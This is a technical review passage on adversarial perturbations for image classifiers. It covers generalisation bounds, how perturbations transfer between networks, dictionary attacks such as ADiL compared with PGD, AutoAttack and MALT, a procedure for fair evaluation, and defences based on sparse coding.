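Patracone, Viallard and colleagues also bound how well their perturbations work on images that the attacker has not seen. Their bound has the same form as a classical result about learners who choose a classifier to fit a sample of data. Here the classifier is fixed, and the attacker chooses a perturbation to fit a sample of images. As with the learner's classifier, the chosen perturbation may suit the sample only by chance.

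Their paper measures this risk with the Rademacher complexity of the set of allowed perturbations. For a single perturbation $u$, with the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

$$R_N = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|u\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i\,\ell(x_i+u)\Big]$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The complexity is high if, for almost any random split of the images, some perturbation fails on one half and succeeds on the other. An attacker with that much freedom can fit anything, so success on the sample proves little.

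The classical bound then says that, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the choice of the $N$ images, every allowed perturbation satisfies

$$\text{average loss on new images}\ \le\ \text{average loss on the sample} + 2R_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2N}}$$

A linear classifier shows the size of these terms. Let the loss be 1 while the original class leads and fall to 0 once the rival leads by 1. If the budget allows the margin to move by at most 2, then $R_N \le 2/\sqrt N$. At 95% confidence, the loss on new images then exceeds the sample loss by at most about 0.05 with 10,000 images. With 128 images, the number used for ADiL's published dictionary, the limit on this gap is 0.46, which is a very weak guarantee for a loss between 0 and 1.

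The allowance grows when the attacker can choose from a set of perturbations. By a standard result, the complexity of choosing the best of $K$ perturbations is at most $K$ times that of using one, which raises the allowance for ten perturbations and 10,000 images to 0.41. The allowance is even larger for deep networks, because the provable limit on how much their margin can change is usually far above 2.

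A tester therefore learns more from a separate test set than from the theoretical bound. With 1,500 held-out images, the average loss on new images exceeds the measured average by at most about 0.03 with 95% confidence, regardless of how many perturbations were learned. The bound is more useful for showing that a set of perturbations generalises better with more training images, a tighter budget and fewer perturbations.

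A guarantee for another classifier requires an extra assumption. New images come from the same distribution as the sample, but the target classifier is a single model trained by someone else, and it may differ from the source in any way. Patracone, Viallard and colleagues extend their theory to transfer and report that their sets transfer better and are more diverse than earlier universal perturbations. One would expect this diversity from the inner minimum. Their training algorithm also has convergence guarantees under Lipschitz assumptions.

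### How many directions do two classifiers share?

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known number, finding that about 25 orthogonal directions per image transfer between two networks trained on MNIST. The experiment counted directions for each image separately, so it did not measure how many atoms a transferable dictionary needs.

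They looked for as many orthogonal perturbations $r_1, \dots, r_k$ as possible around a single image, each within an $L_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ and each raising the loss by at least $\gamma$. If the loss has gradient $g$ and is approximately linear, the largest possible number is

$$k = \left\lfloor\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\|g\|_2}{\gamma}\Big)^2\right\rfloor$$

or the number of pixels if that is smaller. The reason is geometric. The squared inner products of $g$ with orthogonal unit vectors can't add up to more than $\|g\|_2^2$, and each vector has to supply at least $(\gamma/\varepsilon)^2$ of that total. To reach the maximum, one arranges the vectors symmetrically around the gradient, like the ribs of an umbrella around its shaft. (The paper prints the ratio upside down when it applies this result, and its informal summary accordingly has the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ reversed.)

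The number of directions depends on the budget $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier whose boundary lies at a distance $\rho$ from the image, it is $(\varepsilon/\rho)^2$. At $\rho = 1$, a budget of 5 gives 25 directions and a budget of 10 gives 100, although the classifier is sensitive to only one direction. Tramèr and colleagues used a budget of 5. On a 28×28 MNIST image, that typically changes each pixel by 46 levels out of 255, which a person would easily see.

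| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Two convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The figures are averages per image. The fully connected source was a shallower version of its target, so the two had much in common. Convolutional networks are closer to the classifiers people use for photographs, and they shared only about two directions. Perturbations sampled from the space spanned by the directions still fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time.

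The directions also differ from image to image, since each set surrounds that image's own gradient. A dictionary needs directions that many images share. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) stacks FGSM perturbations into a matrix and finds that the matrix's singular values fall off quickly, which suggests that most of the perturbations lie in a small subspace. It finds no such shared direction for adversarially trained classifiers, whose training includes perturbed images.

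Tramèr and colleagues' measurements of decision boundaries may be more useful for a transfer attack. They measured how far each test image was from the boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network in three directions: towards the nearest image of another class, towards an adversarial example and towards a random point. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. For example, in the direction of the nearest image of another class, the logistic regression's boundary was at a distance of about 4 from the image, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary. A perturbation that goes somewhat past the source model's boundary will therefore often cross the target model's as well. The gaps were much larger, however, in the direction of adversarial examples computed on the support vector machine.

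### Is the data distribution the cause?

Liu and Canu look for one adversarial space per dataset. They represent a perturbation as a linear combination of directions followed by a non-linear projection. They learn the directions with a greedy algorithm, which builds the set step by step, making the best available choice each time without revising earlier ones, whereas ADiL keeps adjusting all its atoms together.

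The projection can move a perturbation outside the span of the dictionary's directions. For example, with the single direction $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, a weight of 0.05 gives $(0.04,\ 0.03)$, but a weight of 0.1 gives $(0.08,\ 0.06)$, which is clipped to $(0.05,\ 0.05)$ and is no longer a multiple of the original direction. The perturbations that $M$ directions can produce may therefore span many more than $M$ dimensions.

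Liu and Canu report from experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that the space learned on one network is model-agnostic. They also report that the space learned on a standard network is a subset of the one learned on a robust network. They conclude that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

The subset claim needs a careful test, because a larger subspace captures more of even a random direction. If the robust network's dictionary spans 1,000 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, its span captures about 57% of the length of a random direction. To support the claim, the standard network's atoms need to have much more than 57% of their length in that span. The standard network's span can be a strict subset only if the robust network's span has more dimensions, which would fit the 2019 finding that adversarially trained classifiers have no single shared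 direction.

Other work gives some support to the broader conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, shifting images along the difference between two class means fools several simple kinds of classifier. The attacker can compute this direction from the data alone. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) find that the directions a network uses to classify images are closely linked to those in which it is vulnerable. Networks that learn the same classes from the same images probably rely on similar features, so they should be vulnerable in some of the same directions.

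But classifiers trained on the same data don't always share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models. This could not happen if the data alone determined the adversarial space. Kuvshinova and colleagues' perturbation for a vision transformer also suggests that the model matters, since its grid of dots follows the patches into which the network divides the image, and a convolutional network has no such patches. Calling the data "the underlying cause" is therefore too strong.

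The usual transfer experiment can't show whether an attack transfers because of the data, the training method, or features that most image classifiers learn. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* points out that researchers normally transfer attacks between architectures trained on the same benchmark, and so assume that the models share their data distribution and labels. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) adds that this condition rarely holds in real attacks. *Fast Feature Fool* can't separate these causes either, because it crafts perturbations without images but uses networks trained on the same ImageNet data.

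A better experiment would vary the data and the architecture separately. One could split a dataset's classes into two halves, train a convolutional network and a vision transformer on each half, and learn a separate dictionary on each of the four networks. If the data distribution is the main cause, dictionaries learned on the same half should overlap more than dictionaries learned on the same architecture. Training another network on the same images with shuffled labels would show whether the images are enough or the labels matter too.

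### Tests on newer architectures

Most of the transfer rates a tester can use as baselines come from old networks. Tramèr and colleagues used small MNIST classifiers, and VGG-19 and GoogLeNet both date from 2014. These rates may not carry over to vision transformers, which process images differently.

The closest recent evidence comes from 2026 work by Liu, Shi and colleagues on low-rank perturbations. The directions their decoder learned from a convolutional network's gradients helped both HopSkipJump and Sign-Opt find smaller perturbations for a vision transformer.

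However, both attacks query the transformer throughout the search, so they are closer to computing the codes on the target than to transfer attacks. The decoder is also non-linear, and its advantage disappeared when a linear dictionary replaced it. RisingAttacK has no dictionary to transfer because it builds new atoms for every image.

To test whether a fixed linear dictionary transfers between a convolutional network and a transformer, a tester should learn it on the convolutional network, attack the transformer with codes from both classifiers, and then repeat the test with the networks swapped, because transfer in one direction doesn't imply transfer in the other. For example, many atoms in a dictionary learned on the transformer may represent patch boundaries, and these would be useless against a convolutional network.

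## Comparing dictionary attacks with gradient attacks and testing defended classifiers

In June 2021, Frecon and colleagues compared ADiL with four other attacks on ResNet-18, a deeper network than LeNet. The table gives each attack's fooling rate with a 95% Wilson interval, its rMSE, and an approximate $L_2$ norm. The intervals assume 128 test images, because every rate matches a whole number out of 128, and the norms assume an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5.

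| Dataset | Attack | Fooling rate | 95% interval | rMSE | Approximate $L_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 54.69% | 46–63% | 0.0091 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 74.22% | 66–81% | 0.0056 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 74.22% | 66–81% | 0.032 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | ADiL | 90.63% | 84–95% | 0.071 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal | 77.34% | 69–84% | 0.747 | 20.7 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 22.66% | 16–31% | 0.00054 | 0.10 |
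| ImageNet | DeepFool | 17.19% | 12–25% | 0.00022 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 3.91% | 2–9% | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | ADiL | 38.28% | 30–47% | 0.0458 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet | Universal | 100% | 97–100% | 1.52 | 295 |

ADiL changed more labels than any of the three specific attacks, and sampling error can't explain its lead over PGD. But its perturbations were about 8 times as long as PGD's on CIFAR-10 and 85 times as long on ImageNet, so the fooling rates don't show that ADiL is the stronger attack.

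In the abstract of their April 2021 paper, Frecon and colleagues claim higher fooling rates than the best existing attacks "for smaller adversarial perturbations". Their claim about LeNet in the text is weaker. They say ADiL offers a good trade-off between specific attacks, which made small changes but often failed, and the universal attack, which succeeded more often but made large changes. The ResNet-18 results fit this weaker claim but not the one in the abstract.

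### How large were the perturbations?

The norms in the table are calculated with rMSE as a ratio of lengths, as in the LeNet experiment. If rMSE were a ratio of squared lengths, PGD's rMSE of 0.00054 on ImageNet would mean a perturbation of length 4.5 instead of 0.10.

Results for a similar network favour the first reading. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet images that it classified correctly, and 20 steps of PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 1.0 fooled it on 99.9% of them. PGD could quite plausibly fail on more than three quarters of images with perturbations of length 0.10, but it would have to be badly broken to fail that often at a length of 4.5.

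The same results suggest that ADiL is much weaker than PGD on ImageNet. In Rossolini's tests, even FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 80.1% of images with a single gradient step of length 1.0, while ADiL fooled ResNet-18 on 38% with perturbations nearly nine times as long. The networks and images differ, but probably not enough to reverse the ranking. If rMSE is instead a ratio of squared lengths, ADiL's perturbations would have length 42, making it look even weaker.

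The baselines also look poorly tuned. DeepFool normally continues until the label changes, yet here it failed on most ImageNet images, and its average perturbation was only 0.022% of the image's norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed perturbations of 0.27% on CaffeNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed only 5 of 128 ImageNet labels, although Guo, Frank and Weinberger reached 100% success with it. Too few iterations, or too small a constant $c$ in front of the attack's loss, could produce these results.

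The universal perturbation, by contrast, is too large. On ImageNet, its norm is larger than the image's, so after clipping it mostly replaces the picture. A 100% fooling rate at that size does not measure robustness to small changes.

Dividing each attack's fooling rate by its average perturbation size can still favor the worse attack. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on three of five images, with perturbations of length 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Attack B matches those results and also fools the classifier on the other two images, with perturbations of length 0.9 and 1.5. The average length is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so the ratio favors A, even though B fools the classifier on at least as many images at every perturbation budget.

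### When a dictionary attack can win

At a given budget $\varepsilon$, the perturbations that a dictionary can produce are a subset of all those allowed:

$$\{Dv : \|Dv\| \le \varepsilon\} \subseteq \{e : \|e\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

At the same perturbation budget, an optimal unrestricted attack succeeds on every image where the dictionary attack succeeds. If a tester measures a higher fooling rate for the dictionary attack, the unrestricted attack missed some perturbations that would have fooled the classifier.

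Even then, the dictionary may not be the reason ADiL does better. Suppose a network's top logit exceeds all others by 200. In single-precision arithmetic, the other classes' probabilities round to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy for the correct label is exactly zero and untargeted PGD has no direction to follow. ADiL instead lowers the cross-entropy for a target label, whose gradient is not zero. ADiL would beat PGD here because of its loss, and the advantage would disappear if PGD used the same targeted loss.

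A dictionary attack with no advantage on the source classifier at equal budget can still transfer better to other classifiers, as Patracone and colleagues claim for LIMANS, or take less computing time per image. It saves time overall only if the tester attacks enough images to make up for the time spent learning the atoms, and that number depends on how long the alternative attack takes.

### AutoAttack and MALT

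AutoAttack is the usual reference for a strong attack. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count the passes through the network that each part needs for one image:

| Part | Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted APGD | PGD with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss | 100 | 100 |
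| Targeted APGD | The same with a margin loss, for nine target classes | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | Searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine classes | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square | Random search that reads only the network's outputs | 5,000 | 0 |

AutoAttack needs a total of 9,727 passes for an image that resists every attack. It needs fewer for an image that an early attack succeeds on, because it skips the remaining attacks.

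AutoAttack's targeted parts try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Melamed and colleagues replace this choice with MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting). For each of the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, MALT divides the margin by the length of its gradient, which gives the distance to that class's boundary under a linear model. It then runs targeted APGD on the nine nearest classes. In two of their ImageNet examples, the class that worked ranked 18th by score in one and 52nd in the other.

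MALT's main advantage over AutoAttack is speed. It needs about 1,900 passes per image, and it ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. It was at most slightly stronger. On five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, it lowered the measured accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, which is one to three images out of 5,000. On CIFAR-100, the difference ranged from zero to seven images out of 10,000.

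The method works because these networks are nearly linear over the distance to a typical adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and they measure it on two large robust networks. As the perturbation grew from zero to the largest size allowed, the logits stayed close to their linear approximation in most of the cases they show. The alignment test from the section on gradients relies on the same approximation, so this result also makes that test more credible for robust networks.

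A tester could also replace ADiL's simpler method of choosing a target with MALT's score, using the projected gradient $Pg$ in place of $g$. This requires one backward pass per candidate class.

These pass counts also show when learning a dictionary saves computation. ADiL's LeNet run used 1,000 iterations on 128 images, which is at least 256,000 forward and backward passes. If coding a new image then takes 100 iterations, or 200 passes, ADiL's total, including learning, falls below AutoAttack's worst-case total after 27 images and below MALT's total after 151. It never falls below the total for a 40-step PGD attack, which takes only 80 passes per image.

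### A fair comparison

A tester who wants to know whether a dictionary attack is stronger or cheaper than a gradient-based one can proceed as follows:

1. **Use one norm and the same budgets for every attack.** ADiL's penalties don't enforce a budget, so rescale and clip its perturbations as in the procedure for choosing the settings. Start with $L_2$, because ADiL's penalty limits that norm. A comparison under $L_\infty$ would favour PGD's sign steps unless the dictionary attack also optimises for $L_\infty$.
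2. **Give every attack the same goal.** Run each with the same loss and the same list of target classes. Otherwise a difference may come from the targets.
3. **Tune the baselines.** Use PGD with at least 100 steps and ten random restarts, and choose the step size on validation images. Count an image as fooled if any restart succeeds. Doubling the number of steps should barely change the fooling rate, and a very large budget should bring it close to 100%. Give the dictionary attack the same number of restarts, then run AutoAttack as well.
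4. **Keep learning and testing apart.** Split the images as in that procedure, and learn universal perturbations on the same training set as the atoms.
5. **Count all computation.** Report forward and backward passes per image, with the cost of learning divided by the number of images attacked. Include failed restarts and the line search.
6. **Plot success against budget.** For PGD, run the attack at each budget. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, record the smallest successful perturbation for each image and plot the share of images at or below each budget. Treat a failure as an infinite size.
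7. **List the images that only one attack fools.** A dictionary attack with a lower fooling rate than AutoAttack is still worth adding to a test if it breaks images that AutoAttack leaves standing.

Melamed and colleagues follow the last rule when they compare MALT with AutoAttack. They report that MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, as well as some that AutoAttack did not.

### What a successful attack measures

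A higher fooling rate at equal budget shows that an attacker can do more damage. It doesn't show that ordinary noise of the same size is dangerous. Rossolini measures the difference by sampling perturbations around the direction $u$ that an attack found:

$$\eta = r\,\frac{\kappa u + z}{\|\kappa u + z\|_2}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

This is the $L_2$ version, where $u$ has length 1 and $r$ is the length of the attack's perturbation. The samples are random noise when $\kappa = 0$ and approach the attack's perturbation as $\kappa$ grows. The directional risk is the share of samples that fool the classifier. Rossolini suggests $\kappa = n^{1/4}$ for $n$ pixel values as a reference point for nearly random noise. On ImageNet this is 19.7, and the sampled direction has an inner product of only about 0.05 with $u$.

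For ResNet-50 and an $L_2$ budget of 1.0, the results were:

| Attack | Success rate | Average risk at $\kappa = 19.7$ | $\kappa$ at which the risk reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.1% | 11.7% | 39 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 99.9% | 5.3% | 68 |
| Rossolini's noisy attack | 95.7% | 12.8% | 31 |

PGD had the highest success rate but the lowest risk. For a linear classifier, the direction that crosses the boundary soonest would also have the highest risk, so PGD must be exploiting curvature, probably by finding narrow regions where the label changes. Rossolini's attack averages gradients over random samples around the current perturbation, which leads it towards wider regions.

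Rossolini doesn't test a dictionary attack. A lower fooling rate alone doesn't show that atoms that work on many images point towards wide failure regions, though they might. A tester can calculate the risk of $Dv$ with forward passes only, and should compare it with the risk of a PGD perturbation of the same length.

### Training a classifier on dictionary attacks

Frecon and colleagues also use the dictionary to defend a classifier. They add perturbed images with their correct labels to the training set and train the network on both. They propose two ways of making the extra images:

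- For **adversarial training**, they use the attacks that ADiL found, $x_i + Dv_i$.
- For **noise injection**, they use $x_i + Dz_i$, where each weight in $z_i$ is random and follows a Laplace distribution with mean zero and scale $b$. They estimate $b$ from the codes of the attacks.

Noise injection can produce new perturbations without running an attack, but most of them will not fool the classifier. Unlike real ADiL attacks, these perturbations use a little of every atom, because a Laplace variable is almost never exactly zero. The usual estimate of $b$, the average absolute weight, also makes the noise too small when the real codes are sparse. For the two published LeNet codes, $b$ would be 0.145. If the atoms were orthonormal, the noise would have a root-mean-square length of 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the two attacks.

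The adversarial training version has a different weakness. Its perturbations fool the original classifier but may stop working as training changes the network. Standard adversarial training with PGD instead recomputes the attacks on the current network throughout training.

For LeNet on CIFAR-10, the defence had the following effect on attackers with dictionaries of different sizes. The counts and intervals again assume 128 images:

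| Attacker's atoms | Success rate with the defence | 95% interval | Fewer successes than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.62% | 10–23% | 13 |
| 5 | 30.46% | 23–39% | 33 |
| 10 | 53.90% | 45–62% | 8 |
| 15 | 44.53% | 36–53% | 2 |
| 20 | 56.25% | 48–65% | 2 |

Only the drop for five atoms is clearly larger than sampling error. The drop for two atoms is borderline (p ≈ 0.045, treating the two tests as independent). With 15 or 20 atoms, the defence made almost no difference.

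A plausible explanation is that the network became insensitive to a few directions, while larger dictionaries contain others that still affect it. In the four-pixel example, if training removes the classifier's dependence on the top-bottom atom and leaves the image's margin at 0.18, an attacker with only that atom fails at any budget. But the left-right atom still lowers the margin by 1 per unit of weight, so a perturbation of length 0.18 reaches the boundary.

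Frecon and colleagues don't report which of the two defences they used for this table, how many atoms the defender had, the perturbation sizes, or the accuracy on clean images after the defence. They also don't say whether the attacker learned a new dictionary on the defended network. If not, the test only shows resistance to atoms fitted to the old network. A proper test would relearn the dictionary, then run PGD and AutoAttack without restricting them to its span.

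### Identifying the attack with two dictionaries

A defender can also use dictionaries after an attack has happened. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, try to split an attacked image $x'$ into a clean image and a perturbation:

$$x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a$$

The signal dictionary $D_s$ contains training images, with one block of columns for each class. The attack dictionary $D_a$ contains perturbations computed on those images, with a separate block for each combination of class and attack type ($L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$). Unlike in ADiL, the atoms are not learned, so the dictionaries can be huge. With three attack types and all 60,000 MNIST training images, $D_a$ would have 180,000 columns.

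Many pairs of codes can produce the same attacked image. The method picks the pair that uses few blocks, by solving

$$\min_{c_s,\,c_a}\ \sum_i \|c_s[i]\|_2 + \sum_{i,j}\|c_a[i][j]\|_2 \quad\text{with}\quad x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a$$

where $i$ is the class and $j$ the attack type. This penalty counts blocks in roughly the way an $L_1$ penalty counts weights. With two blocks of two weights each, the code $(3, 4 \mid 0, 0)$ costs 5, while $(3, 0 \mid 4, 0)$ costs 7, although both have an $L_1$ norm of 7. The active block in $c_s$ then gives the image's class, the active block in $c_a$ gives the attack type, and $D_s c_s$ is an estimate of the clean image.

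In practice, Thaker and colleagues allow a small reconstruction error and add a penalty coefficient for each dictionary. Their solver saves time by working only on the few blocks likely to be active.

The method assumes that an attack on a new image is a combination of attacks on training images. Thaker and colleagues justify this for ReLU networks by noting that these networks are linear, apart from a constant, within each of many regions of image space. Within a region, every loss gradient is the same matrix $P_S$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, so all the gradients lie in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes.

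They conclude that one training image of the same class in the same region is enough. This holds for two classes with the cross-entropy loss, where all the logit gradients for a label point the same way. With ten classes, the gradients can span nine dimensions, so the region may need to contain nine suitable training images. The regions of a large network may well be too small to contain that many.

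The argument also fits $L_2$ attacks better than $L_\infty$ attacks. A one-step $L_2$ attack is a scaled gradient, but a one-step $L_\infty$ attack uses the gradient's sign, and the sign of a sum of gradients may not be a linear combination of their signs. For example, the gradients $(3, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, 3)$ add up to $(2, 2, 2)$, whose sign is $(1, 1, 1)$. No linear combination of the original sign vectors, $(1, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, 1)$, gives that result.

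Thaker and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right class and attack type if the blocks' subspaces are far enough apart and the atoms cover each subspace well. They test it on face and digit images. Faces under varying light nearly satisfy the model's assumption that each class fills a low-dimensional subspace, but digits fit it less well. Photographs such as those in ImageNet would be much harder.

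To recognise ADiL attacks, a defender could add the learned atoms to $D_a$ as another block. An attacker who knows both dictionaries could then choose a perturbation that $D_s$ represents as part of another class. Anyone testing this defence should therefore attack the whole procedure, including the solver, and not only the original network.

### Networks built from dictionaries

Other defences put sparse coding into the classifier. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) places it in front of the network, where it codes image patches with a dictionary, keeps only the largest coefficients, and replaces each with +1 or −1. A small perturbation then has no effect unless it changes which coefficients are kept or flips the sign of one.

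Such a step is hard to test with gradients because its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD would get no useful direction even if small successful perturbations existed. A tester can instead use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function for it when calculating gradients.

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, study networks in which every convolutional layer computes a sparse code that reconstructs its input, then passes the code to the next layer. Earlier work had tested such networks mainly against random noise and universal perturbations. Hou and colleagues confirm that a ResNet-18 built this way is more robust to noise than an ordinary one. But under a PGD attack on the whole network, with an $L_\infty$ budget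 of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 0.01%, or 0.13% with a tuned sparsity penalty. Resistance to universal perturbations, the simplest dictionary attacks, was therefore a very poor predictor of resistance to PGD.

They blame the squared reconstruction error, which gives large errors too much influence on the code, and replace it with a mixture of squared and absolute errors:

$$\min_z\ \frac{\beta}{2}\|x - A^*z\|_2^2 + \frac{1-\beta}{2}\|x - A^*z\|_1 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

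Here $x$ is the layer's input, $A^*z$ its reconstruction from the code $z$, and $\beta$ a mixing weight that each layer learns. The solver handles the absolute error by giving each entry a weight of $1/(2|r|)$, where $r$ is the entry's current reconstruction error. An error of 0.01 gets a weight of 50 and an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, so both have the same influence on the code. This explanation fits the deeper layers better than the first layer, because a budget of 8/255 doesn't allow a large change to any single pixel.

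Hou and colleagues combine these "elastic" layers with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with the same budget, for four training methods:

| Training method | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Plain sparse-coding layers | Elastic layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.14% | 43.70% | 52.90% |
| TRADES | 36.40% | 34.90% | 47.20% |
| PORT | 55.14% | 54.00% | 56.30% |
| HAT | 53.16% | 54.30% | 59.07% |

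The improvement with PGD training is large, but the gain with PORT may be noise. Several of these accuracies are multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with a test on 1,000 images, where the sampling error would be about 3 percentage points. Under an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the elastic layers lowered PORT's accuracy from 73.8% to 72.2%.

The evaluation included adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. PGD calculated gradients through every step of the sparse-coding solver and did more damage than transferred attacks. Using BPDA for the soft-thresholding step lowered accuracy only from 53.29% to 53.20%. Hou and colleagues also compared the automatic gradients with numerical estimates and found differences of about 0.1%. Together with the results from AutoAttack, whose Square attack uses no gradients, these checks are good evidence that the defence does more than hide gradients.

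Some of the robustness may still come from attacks that stopped too early. After PGD training, the elastic network kept 60.8% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 53.2% under PGD, a wider gap than for the ordinary network (46.7% and 44.4%). At a budget of 32/255, the elastic network with HAT training kept 13.7% accuracy under PGD but 2.1% under AutoAttack. PGD evidently misses many perturbations on these networks, so the BPDA test, which gives about the same accuracy as PGD, doesn't rule out that stronger attacks would find more. Running MALT, or PGD with more steps and restarts, would take little compute and help check this.
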